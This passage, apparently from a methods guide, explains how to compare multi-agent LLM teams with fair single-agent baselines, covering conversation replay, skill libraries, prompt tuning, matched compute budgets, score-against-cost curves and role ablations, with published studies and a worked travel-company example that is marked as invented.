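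A badly built vote also makes a weak baseline. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that a vote over five answers scored 37.7 on MATH, while a single call scored 51.3. In Huang and colleagues' study, voting raised the MATH score by more than three points with both models. The score of 37.7 probably reflects a fault in the vote or the scoring, which can happen when the program counts ½ and 0.5 as different answers. When a vote scores far below a single call, researchers should look for such a fault before they report the result.

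### One agent that plays every role

A team's prompts contain a procedure, such as planning first and checking last, and a single agent can follow the same procedure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (by Xu and colleagues, from January 2026) tests this by replaying a team as one conversation:

1. Start a conversation with the task and the general instructions.
2. Use the team's own routing rules to decide which role acts next, and add that role's prompt to the end of the conversation.
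3. Let the model respond in that role, with the whole conversation so far in view.
4. Run any tool the model calls and add the result.
5. Repeat until the team's rules end the task.

The replay can take less computation than the team because the server can reuse earlier results. For each input token, the model computes keys and values, two sets of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. The server can store these in a key–value (KV) cache, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model has to process only the new part. In a team, each agent's context usually begins with its own role prompt, so the model processes the shared material again for every agent. The replay adds each new role prompt at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the server can reuse the cache.

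Suppose *L*ₜ is the number of tokens visible at step *t* and Δ*L*ₜ is the number added since the previous step. The team then reads the sum of *L*ₜ tokens, while the replay reads only the sum of Δ*L*ₜ. For example, if three steps see 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the team reads 6,000 tokens and the replay reads 3,000. These totals exclude the tokens that each system generates.

Xu and colleagues replayed teams from two automatic design methods. AFlow, an existing method, tests many variants of a workflow and keeps the good ones. OneFlow, their own, adds a second model that revises each proposal to reduce its cost, and it tends to find designs with fewer agents and longer prompts. GPT-4o mini ran all the agents. These are the averages and total costs over six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and question answering:

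| System | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 72.9 | not reported |
| One call with step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | not reported |
| Vote over five answers | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow team | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow replay | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow team | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow replay | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Both replays clearly beat the hand-written baselines, so most of the teams' advantage did not require separate agents. The paper's conclusion that a single agent can match the team holds for OneFlow, whose replay equalled or slightly beat the team on all six benchmarks. AFlow's replay scored lower than its team on four of the six, including by 3.7 points on HotpotQA.

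A possible reason is that some workflows ask for several independent answers, and in one conversation the later answers can draw on the earlier ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* lists four things that one conversation cannot faithfully reproduce: independent sampling, debate between opponents, information that only one agent has, and agents that run on different models. One conversation can reproduce pipelines, a router with workers, and a writer and critic taking turns.

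Xu and colleagues also prove that the replay and the team produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools are deterministic, the routing depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and both systems make the same random choices. But the proof assumes that every agent sees the whole conversation, and in most teams each agent sees only part of it. When they replayed an AFlow team with the open model Qwen-3 8B, the average input grew from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens because each role could see the earlier steps. The extra context may have helped, since the score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. The replay is therefore a strong baseline, but not an exact copy of the team.

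The cost advantage is also less certain than the table suggests. For GPT-4o mini, the replay costs are estimates that count each message once. This assumes that rereading cached text is free, but providers usually charge a reduced price for it. For Qwen-3 8B, the paper reports measured running times. The replay was faster than the team with AFlow's design (53.5 seconds per task against 55.0) but slower with OneFlow's (4.8 against 4.3).

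If a team beats its own replay, the separate contexts are probably helping. For example, a Reviewer that has not read the Executor's reasoning may be more likely to notice the Executor's mistakes. But the replay keeps the role prompts, so this comparison does not test whether the roles themselves matter.

### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can also draw on the team's expertise through skills, which are packages of instructions that it loads when needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* turns each role of a team into one or more skills, each with a short description for selecting it and instructions for carrying it out. In the paper's main comparison, one call to GPT-4o mini worked through sections such as "decompose", "solve" and "verify", in place of three or four separate agents.

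The single call scored 92% on school maths problems, against the team's 94%, and 88% on HotpotQA, against 84%. It used 54% fewer tokens on average. Both systems scored 100% on HumanEval, but the test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked.

In the same paper, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. These are old models, and newer ones may do better with large libraries. In any case, a baseline with one skill for each of three roles is far below the library sizes at which accuracy fell.

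Estimates of how much skills help vary widely. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), the same agents averaged 56.8% with a skill library and 45.0% without it, across four models and seven kinds of work. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), describes a test of 49 public programming skills on about 565 tasks, in which the average gain was only 1.2%. Of those skills, 39 brought no improvement and three made the results worse.

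Part of the difference may come from how well the skills fit the tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticises the existing evidence for coming almost entirely from settings where someone has picked the right skill for the task. It compares how an agent performs with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a library of skills from which it must choose.

Role prompts can contain hand-picked instructions of the same kind. In Orogat and colleagues' experiment, such instructions mattered far more than the job title. If the team's prompts explain how to do the task, the single agent needs the same explanation, either in its prompt or as a skill.

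### Teams that mix models

When a team's agents run on different models, the team should also beat its best member working alone. Otherwise, its lead over a weaker model may only show that one member is strong. Researchers should pick the best member using separate trial tasks, because picking it on the test tasks favours whichever model scored well there by chance.

The evidence on mixed teams conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert, even when told which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise instead of deferring to the expert. By contrast, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that mixed teams of four or more agents beat the best single model on Formal Logic by up to 14.28 percentage points. The best single model also ran as a team of the same size,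 so neither a strong member nor the number of agents can explain the lead.

The replay method doesn't cover teams that mix different models, because one model can't use another model's stored keys and values or reproduce its answers. Xu and colleagues therefore ran only a small trial, in which AFlow designed teams that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These teams never led the best one-model team by more than 0.4 points, and they trailed it by more than four points on both programming benchmarks. The researchers stress that a better-designed mixture might do better.

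The candidates for best model should include every model the developer could have used, not just those in the team. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* first compared each mixed pair of models with one-model teams built from either member of the pair. When it allowed one-model teams built from any of its four models, at matched cost, the strongest gains from mixing shrank but did not disappear. A one-model team built on a third model often came close to the mixed team in both cost and accuracy.

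### Equal tuning effort

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tuned the prompts of both sides, and their results show how much unequal tuning can matter. They used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts on the basis of traces and scores from earlier runs, and applied it to a single model and to four team layouts on nine benchmarks. For the layout with the highest average, in which all the agents exchange messages, the team's lead depended on who received the tuning:

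| Team's lead in percentage points | Single model untuned (49.9) | Single model tuned (54.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Team untuned (59.0) | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Team tuned (61.3) | 11.4 | 7.2 |

A developer who tuned only the team would have reported a lead of 11.4 points, more than 1.5 times the lead when both sides were tuned. Tuning reversed the order on HotpotQA, where the single model scored 26% against the best team's 29% before tuning, and 39% against 32% afterwards.

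The teams' remaining average lead of 7.2 points may not come from teamwork. In this layout, a majority vote decided the answer on question-answering tasks, and tests were used to choose among the agents' programs on programming tasks. The single model gave only one answer, so there was nothing to select from. The natural next baseline would be to run the tuned single model several times and apply the same vote and tests to its answers.

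Tuning can also lower scores. One team's score on MATH fell from 76% to 60% after GEPA rewrote its prompts. Each side should therefore keep its original prompts unless the new ones do better on separate trial tasks.

A baseline with a one-line prompt probably has the most to gain from tuning. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) found that automatic tuning helped a team of research agents much more when it started from minimal prompts than when it started from good prompts written by experts. The test set had only 50 queries, all from computer science, but the pattern is unsurprising.

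Equal effort means matching the work put into worked examples, hand editing and the search over designs, as well as automatic tuning. If a program tries 20 team designs and keeps the best, the single agent should get 20 variants too, because the best of 20 trial scores is partly luck. The final comparison must then use tasks that were not used in either search. A team also has more prompts to improve, so an equal number of trial runs leaves fewer runs for each prompt. Equal total spending is usually the fairest rule, since it reflects what a developer would pay to build either system. The paper should state how much effort each side received, whichever rule it uses.

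### Baselines for the invented example

The travel company's developers have so far run only the weakest baseline. All three agents in their team use the same model, so they don't need a best-member baseline. They plan these five systems:

- **One attempt.** This is the existing single agent, which uses 3,000 tokens per request.
- **Same tools and retry loop.** One agent gets the team's database tools and error messages. It can check and revise its work as many times as the Reviewer could send work back.
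- **Whole budget.** The same agent may use up to 18,000 tokens per request, as the team does.
- **Repeated attempts.** The single agent makes up to six independent attempts, less whatever the selector costs. Each attempt works on its own copy of the bookings database. A selector with the Reviewer's instructions decides which copy's changes to keep.
- **Every role in one conversation.** One agent receives the Planner's, Executor's and Reviewer's prompts in turn and sees everything that it has written in the earlier roles.

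Every system gets the same fare rules and company policies. The developers give each one the same total tuning effort, on the same trial requests, before running any of them on the 200 test requests. The original single agent's prompt never had this tuning, so they rerun that baseline too.

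## Matching the computing budget

The travel company's team of agents uses six times as many tokens per request as the single agent. The company's developers want to compare the two on equal computing budgets, but a budget can be measured in several resources, and systems that match on one can differ widely on the others. The developers also need to check how much each system used, because an agent allowed 18,000 tokens may stop after 5,000.

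### What to hold equal

| Resource held equal | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens (intermediate reasoning only) | Does dividing the reasoning between agents improve it? | The text that agents read, including each other's messages |
| All tokens, read and written | Does the team get more out of the same amount of text? | Price differences between models, and between reading and writing |
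| Model calls | Does the team get more out of the same number of requests to the model? | The length of each call |
| Turns | Does the team do better with the same number of chances to act and react? | The length of each turn |
| Money | Which system should a buyer choose at this price? | Speed, and later price changes |
| Elapsed time | Which system gives the better result by a deadline? | How much computation runs in parallel |

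Counting thinking tokens suits a study of reasoning, but it can badly understate the cost of agents that use tools, because such an agent rereads its whole record before each action. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes a study of coding agents in which the high cost came from this input, not from what the agents wrote.

Counting calls can mislead too. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and the baseline is a vote over independent attempts by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many attempts would use as many tokens as the debate. One attempt reads a prompt of *c* tokens and writes *ℓ* tokens. The debate makes *KT* calls of this size, and in every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest messages of the other *K* − 1 agents. Dividing the debate's total by *c* + *ℓ* gives the number of attempts:

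*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*).

With five agents, three rounds and prompts as long as the answers (*r* = 0.5), *k* is 15 + 20 = 35. A vote over five attempts would match the number of agents, and a vote over 15 would match the number of calls, but only a vote over 35 would match the number of tokens.

No experiment can hold all of these resources equal. Researchers should therefore choose which one to match, based on their question, before they see any results, and record the others for both systems.

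### Caps and consumption

Most "matched budgets" are caps, which limit what a system may use. Consumption is what it does use. When the two differ, a reader has to know in which direction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for this:

- If the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resource, the team's lead over that baseline can't be due to the resource.
- If a baseline that used no more of the resource matches or beats the team, the team has no advantage over the best single-agent method at that budget.
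- If the team beats a baseline that used less, the result is undetermined, because the extra resource might explain the lead.

More computation can also make an agent worse, for example when it reconsiders a right answer and changes it to a wrong one. Researchers should therefore use separate trial tasks to choose the baseline's best setting within the budget, then run the baseline at that setting.

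Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. In 356 of them, the team did not outperform a baseline that used no more computation. It did in 51, and the other 109 were undetermined. These proportions don't represent the literature as a whole, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems.

### Equal thinking tokens on multi-hop questions

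The most detailed test at equal thinking tokens is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, published by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela in April 2026. A multi-hop question requires several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. Tran and Kiela tested agents without tools on the FRAMES benchmark and the four-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. They used models from three families: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

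The single agent received the whole thinking budget for one call. Five team designs divided the same budget between their agents:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, one worker takes each step, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, which workers answer at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** a Solver, a Fact Extractor, a Skeptic and a Second Solver all work on the full question.
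- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other, and a judge picks the better answer.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The ensemble's workers exchange no messages, so it is close to the repeated-attempts baseline. Tran and Kiela tested six budgets. The following scores are average accuracies over the four models and two benchmarks:

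| System | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Single agent, longer-thinking prompt | 33.7% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent led the best team by 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 points at 10,000, so the word "outperform" in the paper's title describes the middle budgets better than the largest one. The sequential team, which Tran and Kiela consider the closest counterpart to a single agent, trailed the single agent by about four points at both budgets.

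The budgets were upper limits, and under the 10,000-token limit the systems used very different amounts. On FRAMES with Qwen3-30B, the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens per question, the debate team 4,061 and the ensemble 5,571. These teams used three to four times as many thinking tokens as the single agent and did no better. The difference in usage favoured the teams, so it strengthens the case against them.

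At 100 tokens, most of the teams did better than the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system can produce a useful line of reasoning in so few tokens. Their detailed figures suggest that the debate team may also have exceeded the limit when it ran on Gemini models. Its lead averaged about 14 points with the two Gemini models and only 2 with the two open models. By Google's own count, the single agent used 84 thinking tokens with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the debate team used more than 300, three times the supposed limit.

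### Gemini's unspent budget

Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit, and Gemini underused large budgets. On MuSiQue with a budget of 10,000 tokens, Google counted 1,687 tokens for the single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens, almost the same as with a budget of 1,000. The sequential team produced more visible reasoning at every budget, probably because it made several calls.

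Nobody outside Google can tell whether the difference between 1,687 and 359 is hidden reasoning or an artefact of the counting method. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budget, the only quantity they could set. Their Gemini results compare systems at the same requested budget, which may differ from the amount of thinking the model did.

A longer-thinking prompt, meant to get the single agent to use more of its budget, tells it to look for ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations, choose one and then answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at a budget of 10,000 tokens, this prompt raised the token count from 1,687 to 3,000 and accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%, higher than any multi-agent team's. With Qwen3-30B, it lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 24.8%. The prompt also changes what the agent thinks about, so these results don't isolate the effect of thinking longer. They do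 show that a single-agent baseline can lose because its prompt didn't get it to use enough of its budget.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue remains an exception to the paper's conclusion. The debate team beat the ordinary single agent there at all six budgets, by 3 to 10 points. With the longer-thinking prompt, the single agent closed the gap at 2,000 tokens, but at 10,000 it scored 43.6% and debate scored 45.8%.

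### Which questions each system gets right

Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with the sequential team question by question, on 1,175 MuSiQue questions at 1,000 tokens:

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the single agent is right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the sequential team is right | 72 | 60 |
| Both are right | 265 | 209 |
| Both are wrong | 714 | 810 |

These counts are more convincing than the paper's confidence intervals, some of which are implausibly narrow. For example, the interval for Qwen3-30B alone on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens runs from 26.8% to 27.6%, although sampling 1,175 questions would by itself add an uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way.

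The two systems fail on different questions, and the reasoning records suggest that the single agent misses some because it does not search its memory widely enough. On questions that only the team answered correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning for 41.7% of these questions, and in the single agent's for 12.5%.

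In the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the pattern reversed. The correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning in 42.7% of cases and in the team's in 18.6%. The single agent stayed closer to the wording of the question, while the team moved on to other candidate answers. In 23 of these cases, the team wrote down the correct answer but did not give it as its final response. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases that only the team got right.

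This analysis covers one team design, so we can't use it to explain why debate did better. But it shows that when agents hand work on, a correct intermediate result can be lost in any message or in the final aggregation.

### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to win. It uses mutual information, written *I*(*Y*; *C*), which measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The argument has five steps:

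1. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages from which a team produces its answer. The team makes *M* out of *C*, possibly with some randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*).
2. For anyone who already knows *C*, the messages add nothing about *Y*. In symbols, *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = 0.
3. The information that *C* and *M* together carry about *Y* can be split in two ways: *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*).
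4. The second term on the left is zero, and the second term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). This is the data-processing inequality: processing a text cannot add information about the answer.
5. The same holds for errors. Take any rule for guessing *Y* from *M*. A reader who has *C* can generate *M* from it and apply the same rule, with the same chance of error. So the lowest error rate possible with *C* is no higher than the lowest possible with *M*.

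The proof is correct, but it assumes an ideal reader who extracts everything useful from the context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". It doesn't account for the number of tokens. In step 5, the single agent has to produce the team's messages for itself, and a real model needs tokens to do that. A reader with ten minutes may answer more questions correctly from a good summary than from the whole book, even though the summary contains less information.

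Step 1 also fails if an agent fetches something that was not in *C*. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) separates the two ways extra work can help by writing a planner's error rate as *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*). Here *H* is the information available so far, *V* is the lowest error rate possible with that information, and *e* is the additional error from using it badly.

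Their example is a service centre that can handle only eleven of twelve appointments itself. A reviewer who recounts the appointments and notices that the plan exceeds capacity lowers *e*. A specialist who opens another record and finds an outside provider for the twelfth lowers *V*, which rereading could not do. The information argument therefore stops applying when agents can search. But a single agent with access to the same records could open that one too, so this alone is not a reason to prefer a team.

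### When a long context becomes a burden

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replace the ideal reader with one that makes more mistakes as its context grows. In their model, a single agent incurs an "attention tax" at each step because its context includes everything from the earlier steps. A team gives each agent a fresh context but incurs a "handoff tax" whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. The team outperforms the single agent when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the total handoff tax.

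They illustrate this with hypothetical figures for an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff adds a loss of about 2%, so handoffs worsen performance on a short ledger but improve it on a long one.

Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that a team would overtake the single agent at about 10 transactions. Both systems had the same thinking budget per step. The team won at all three tested lengths (20, 50 and 100 transactions), with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. Anchan and Sen did not test ledgers of fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover is untested.

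The agents in this team all did the same kind of work on successive parts of the ledger, so the result supports using fresh contexts rather than specialist roles. A single agent that regularly cleared its context might gain as much, as with Guo and colleagues' long documents.

Tran and Kiela looked for a similar reversal by damaging the agents' reasoning. They let Qwen3-30B think for up to 1,000 tokens, corrupted part of the text it had produced, and then had it answer from the damaged version:

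| Damage to the reasoning text | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30% of words masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |

The team overtook the single agent under heavy replacement and, by a smaller margin, under heavy masking, but not when the researchers deleted 70% of the words or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences.

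This is weak evidence about long documents, because the procedure corrupted only the agents' own reasoning, not the question. It may also have favoured the team, because the messages between workers arrived undamaged and the single agent had no such messages to rely on.

### Studies that favour teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion from Tran and Kiela. Their paper appeared at a student workshop of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and estimated the running time of each method. The best result for each was:

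| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency (a vote over 10 answers) | 68.7% |
| Debate (4 agents, 2 rounds) | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents (5 proposers, 4 layers) | 71.4% |

Wunderlich and colleagues report that, at comparable computing budgets, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7 points. In mixture-of-agents, several proposers answer the question, each later layer of proposers reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones, and then an aggregator writes the final answer. The same model filled every position in their mixture-of-agents system.

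Both margins are small for this sample. Each accuracy has a 95% interval of about three points either way, though a paired analysis might be more precise because the methods answered the same questions. The researchers also picked the best of several configurations for each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary and self-consistency has only one, so those two methods had more chances of a lucky high score. However, self-consistency stopped improving at about 10 answers while mixture-of-agents kept improving, which is harder to attribute to luck.

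Several differences could explain the conflict with Tran and Kiela's results. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model without a separate thinking phase, which may gain more from seeing other answers. Their questions had a fixed list of options, and their single agent voted over several answers, whereas Tran and Kiela's made one long attempt. They also measured the computing budget in estimated time instead of thinking tokens. A model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so reading other agents' messages adds relatively little to the estimated time.

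Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the same methods on MMLU-Pro but counted every token. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions, a debate among five agents scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below self-consistency at equal tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8). The choice of which resource to match may explain part of the difference from Wunderlich and colleagues' results, but the model and team configurations also differed. Even if the gains in the ACL study are real, they are evidence for communication between identical agents, not for dividing agents into roles.

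Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports a much larger gain. On the company's internal research test, a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 did alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by splitting the list between subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed.

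Anthropic does not present this as a comparison at equal computing budgets. It says such teams succeed mainly because they can put enough tokens into a problem. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes the company as saying that, compared with a chat, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If the two averages cover similar work, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

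The share of variance is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a single agent with four times the tokens would have caught up. Its context might have filled up long before it reached the last company. The information argument leaves out three features that favour a team, and this task had all of them: the answers had to come from new searches, the searches were independent of each other, and there was too much material for one agent to read comfortably. Tran and Kiela's questions had none of these features, so the two findings are compatible.

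### An exercise in token accounting

A claim that budgets were matched is worth checking against the paper's own numbers. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial. In a third passage, they give the teams' token budgets as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. Their averages over all six benchmarks allow a check:

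| System | Turns | Extra turns | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 tokens | Implied tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 67.7 | 1 |
| Independent workers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 13.6 | 4.8 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Dividing the success rate by the successes per 1,000 tokens gives a figure proportional to token use. This is 45.2 / 13.6 = 3.32 for the hybrid team and 46.6 / 67.7 = 0.69 for the single agent, so the team used about 4.8 times as many tokens.

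If every system had used 4,800 tokens, successes per 1,000 tokens would differ only as much as the success rates do. The hybrid team would be within 3% of the single agent, but the published figures differ fivefold. The simplest explanation is either that the systems had an equal cap of some kind but used very different numbers of tokens, or that the matched count leaves out many of the tokens included in the efficiency figure.

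Teams that lost on PlanCraft probably lost despite using more tokens, so their losses are, if anything, stronger evidence against them. It is unclear whether the orchestrator team's 80.8% gain on Finance Agent came from working as a team or from using more tokens, because it may have used about three times as many as the single agent. The table's token figures are averages over all the benchmarks, so the team's use on Finance Agent alone could have been higher or lower.

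### What buyers need to know

Comparing systems at equal tokens helps to explain why a team scores higher, which matters for a specialisation claim. A comparison meant to show outcomes for buyers should hold money or time equal instead. If a team finishes a merger report correctly by noon, a bank may not care that it used four times as much computation as a single agent.

The single-agent baseline needs the same spending limit or the same deadline as the multi-agent system. A single agent can make six attempts in parallel, which takes about as long as the slowest attempt plus the time to select an answer. A Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer usually have to wait for each other. Researchers who report time should therefore state whether they mean elapsed time or the total time of all the calls.

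Matching budgets in money gives different results from matching them in tokens because prices differ between models. In Kim and colleagues' study, each percentage point gained by the hybrid team cost about $0.008 with OpenAI's models and $0.024 with Anthropic's. Prices matter even more for teams that mix models. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose when to call three OpenAI models under low, medium and high budget settings. They reported the accuracy and total cost of each setting alongside those of each OpenAI model alone.

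On 500 maths problems, the high setting scored 95.8% for $5.87, and OpenAI's o3 model alone scored 93.8% for $5.64. Some buyers would pay the extra 23 cents for ten more correct answers. On harder competition problems, the medium setting scored 79.2% for $2.33, while o3 alone scored 84.2% for $2.05. The medium setting cost more and did worse there, so buyers have no reason to choose it for such problems. Reporting only accuracy, or only the high setting, would have hidden this.

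### Score-against-cost curves

A comparison at one budget can favour whichever system happens to suit that budget. In Tran and Kiela's study, most of the teams led at 100 tokens, the single agent led at 1,000, and several systems were level at 10,000. A curve of score against cost shows all of this at once. To draw one:

1. Run each system at several budgets, and continue until its score stops rising.
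2. Record what each run used, including failed runs, judges, selectors and messages between agents. List cached input separately.
3. Plot the score against average consumption, not against the cap, and show the uncertainty of each point.
4. Compare the scores at equal cost, and the costs at equal score.
5. Do not extend a curve beyond the largest budget tested.

Comparing how many thinking tokens systems need to reach the same score is often more useful. On FRAMES with Qwen3-30B, the single agent reached 26.3% with 1,307 thinking tokens per question, while the ensemble needed 5,571 to reach the same score. The parallel-roles team reached 27.1% with 4,850. Someone who wanted the highest score might choose the parallel roles, but would use almost four times as many thinking tokens as the single agent for a gain of less than one point, which could be chance.

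Researchers can get one point on the curve from a debate without extra computation. The agents' first answers are independent attempts, so researchers can take a vote over them before any discussion. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, stopping at that vote would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within chance.

### Equal tokens in the invented example

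The travel company's developers choose all tokens, read and written, as the resource to match. Two of their planned baselines may use 18,000 per request. In one long run, a single agent can keep revising its work until it reaches the limit. In the repeated attempts, each of the six uses 2,700 tokens and the selector uses the remaining 1,800. The original single attempt, rerun with its newly tuned prompt, again solves 124 requests. The invented results are:

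| Invented example | Tokens used per request | Requests solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3,000 | 124 (62%) |
| One long run | 11,000 | 130 (65%) |
| Six attempts and a selector | 18,000 | 136 (68%) |
| Team | 18,000 | 140 (70%) |

The long run was allowed 18,000 tokens but used 11,000 on average, usually because the agent treated the request as finished. The cause of the team's 10-request lead over it is therefore undetermined. The developers could ask the agent to check its work again before stopping, and see whether the additional tokens help.

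The team's lead fell from 16 requests to four when the single agent had the same number of tokens, spread over six attempts, and a way to choose between them. The developers can no longer attribute the other 12 requests to the division into Planner, Executor and Reviewer. Extra tokens can't explain the remaining lead of four, but a difference of four in 200 could easily be chance.

The company's managers may still want the team, since it solved the most requests. It used 15,000 more tokens per request than one attempt, or 3 million more across the 200 requests, and solved 16 more of them. That is 187,500 extra tokens for each additional request solved, compared with 250,000 for the six attempts. Whether either is worth buying depends on the price of tokens and the cost of having staff handle a request instead.

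## Testing whether the roles cause the gain

A team of agents can beat a single agent even when its members have no separate roles. Yang and colleagues had three copies of the model gpt-oss-120b take turns on 1,600 competition maths problems, all with the same general prompt. This team solved 81.9% of the problems, and a team with Planner, Executor and Reviewer prompts solved 80.3%, so the team without roles did at least as well. A single agent with the same cap on model calls solved 79.0%, but its runs came from an earlier data collection, so comparing it with the teams is approximate.

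A role ablation tests the division of labour directly, by deleting the agents' roles or swapping them for others.

### Deleting and swapping roles

To delete the roles from a team:

1. Keep the model, the number of agents, the order in which they act, their tools, the cap on calls and the feedback they receive.
2. Replace the role prompts with one general prompt for every agent. Remove the prohibitions as well as the duties, because an instruction not to solve the problem may divide the work more than a job description does.
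3. Run both versions on the same tasks, with the same scoring.
4. Use the traces to check that the original team divided the work and the changed team did not.

Without the last step, equal scores could mean either that dividing the work doesn't help or that the original team never divided it.

Researchers can also swap the roles for others. This tests whether the roles are better than the wrong ones, whereas deleting them tests whether they are better than none. Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, used software that designs a team's roles and connections from a few dozen training examples. They designed teams for six kinds of question, then gave each team roles designed for another kind. Accuracy fell by 13.0 percentage points on average. When they swapped the connections between the agents instead, it fell by 1.2 points.

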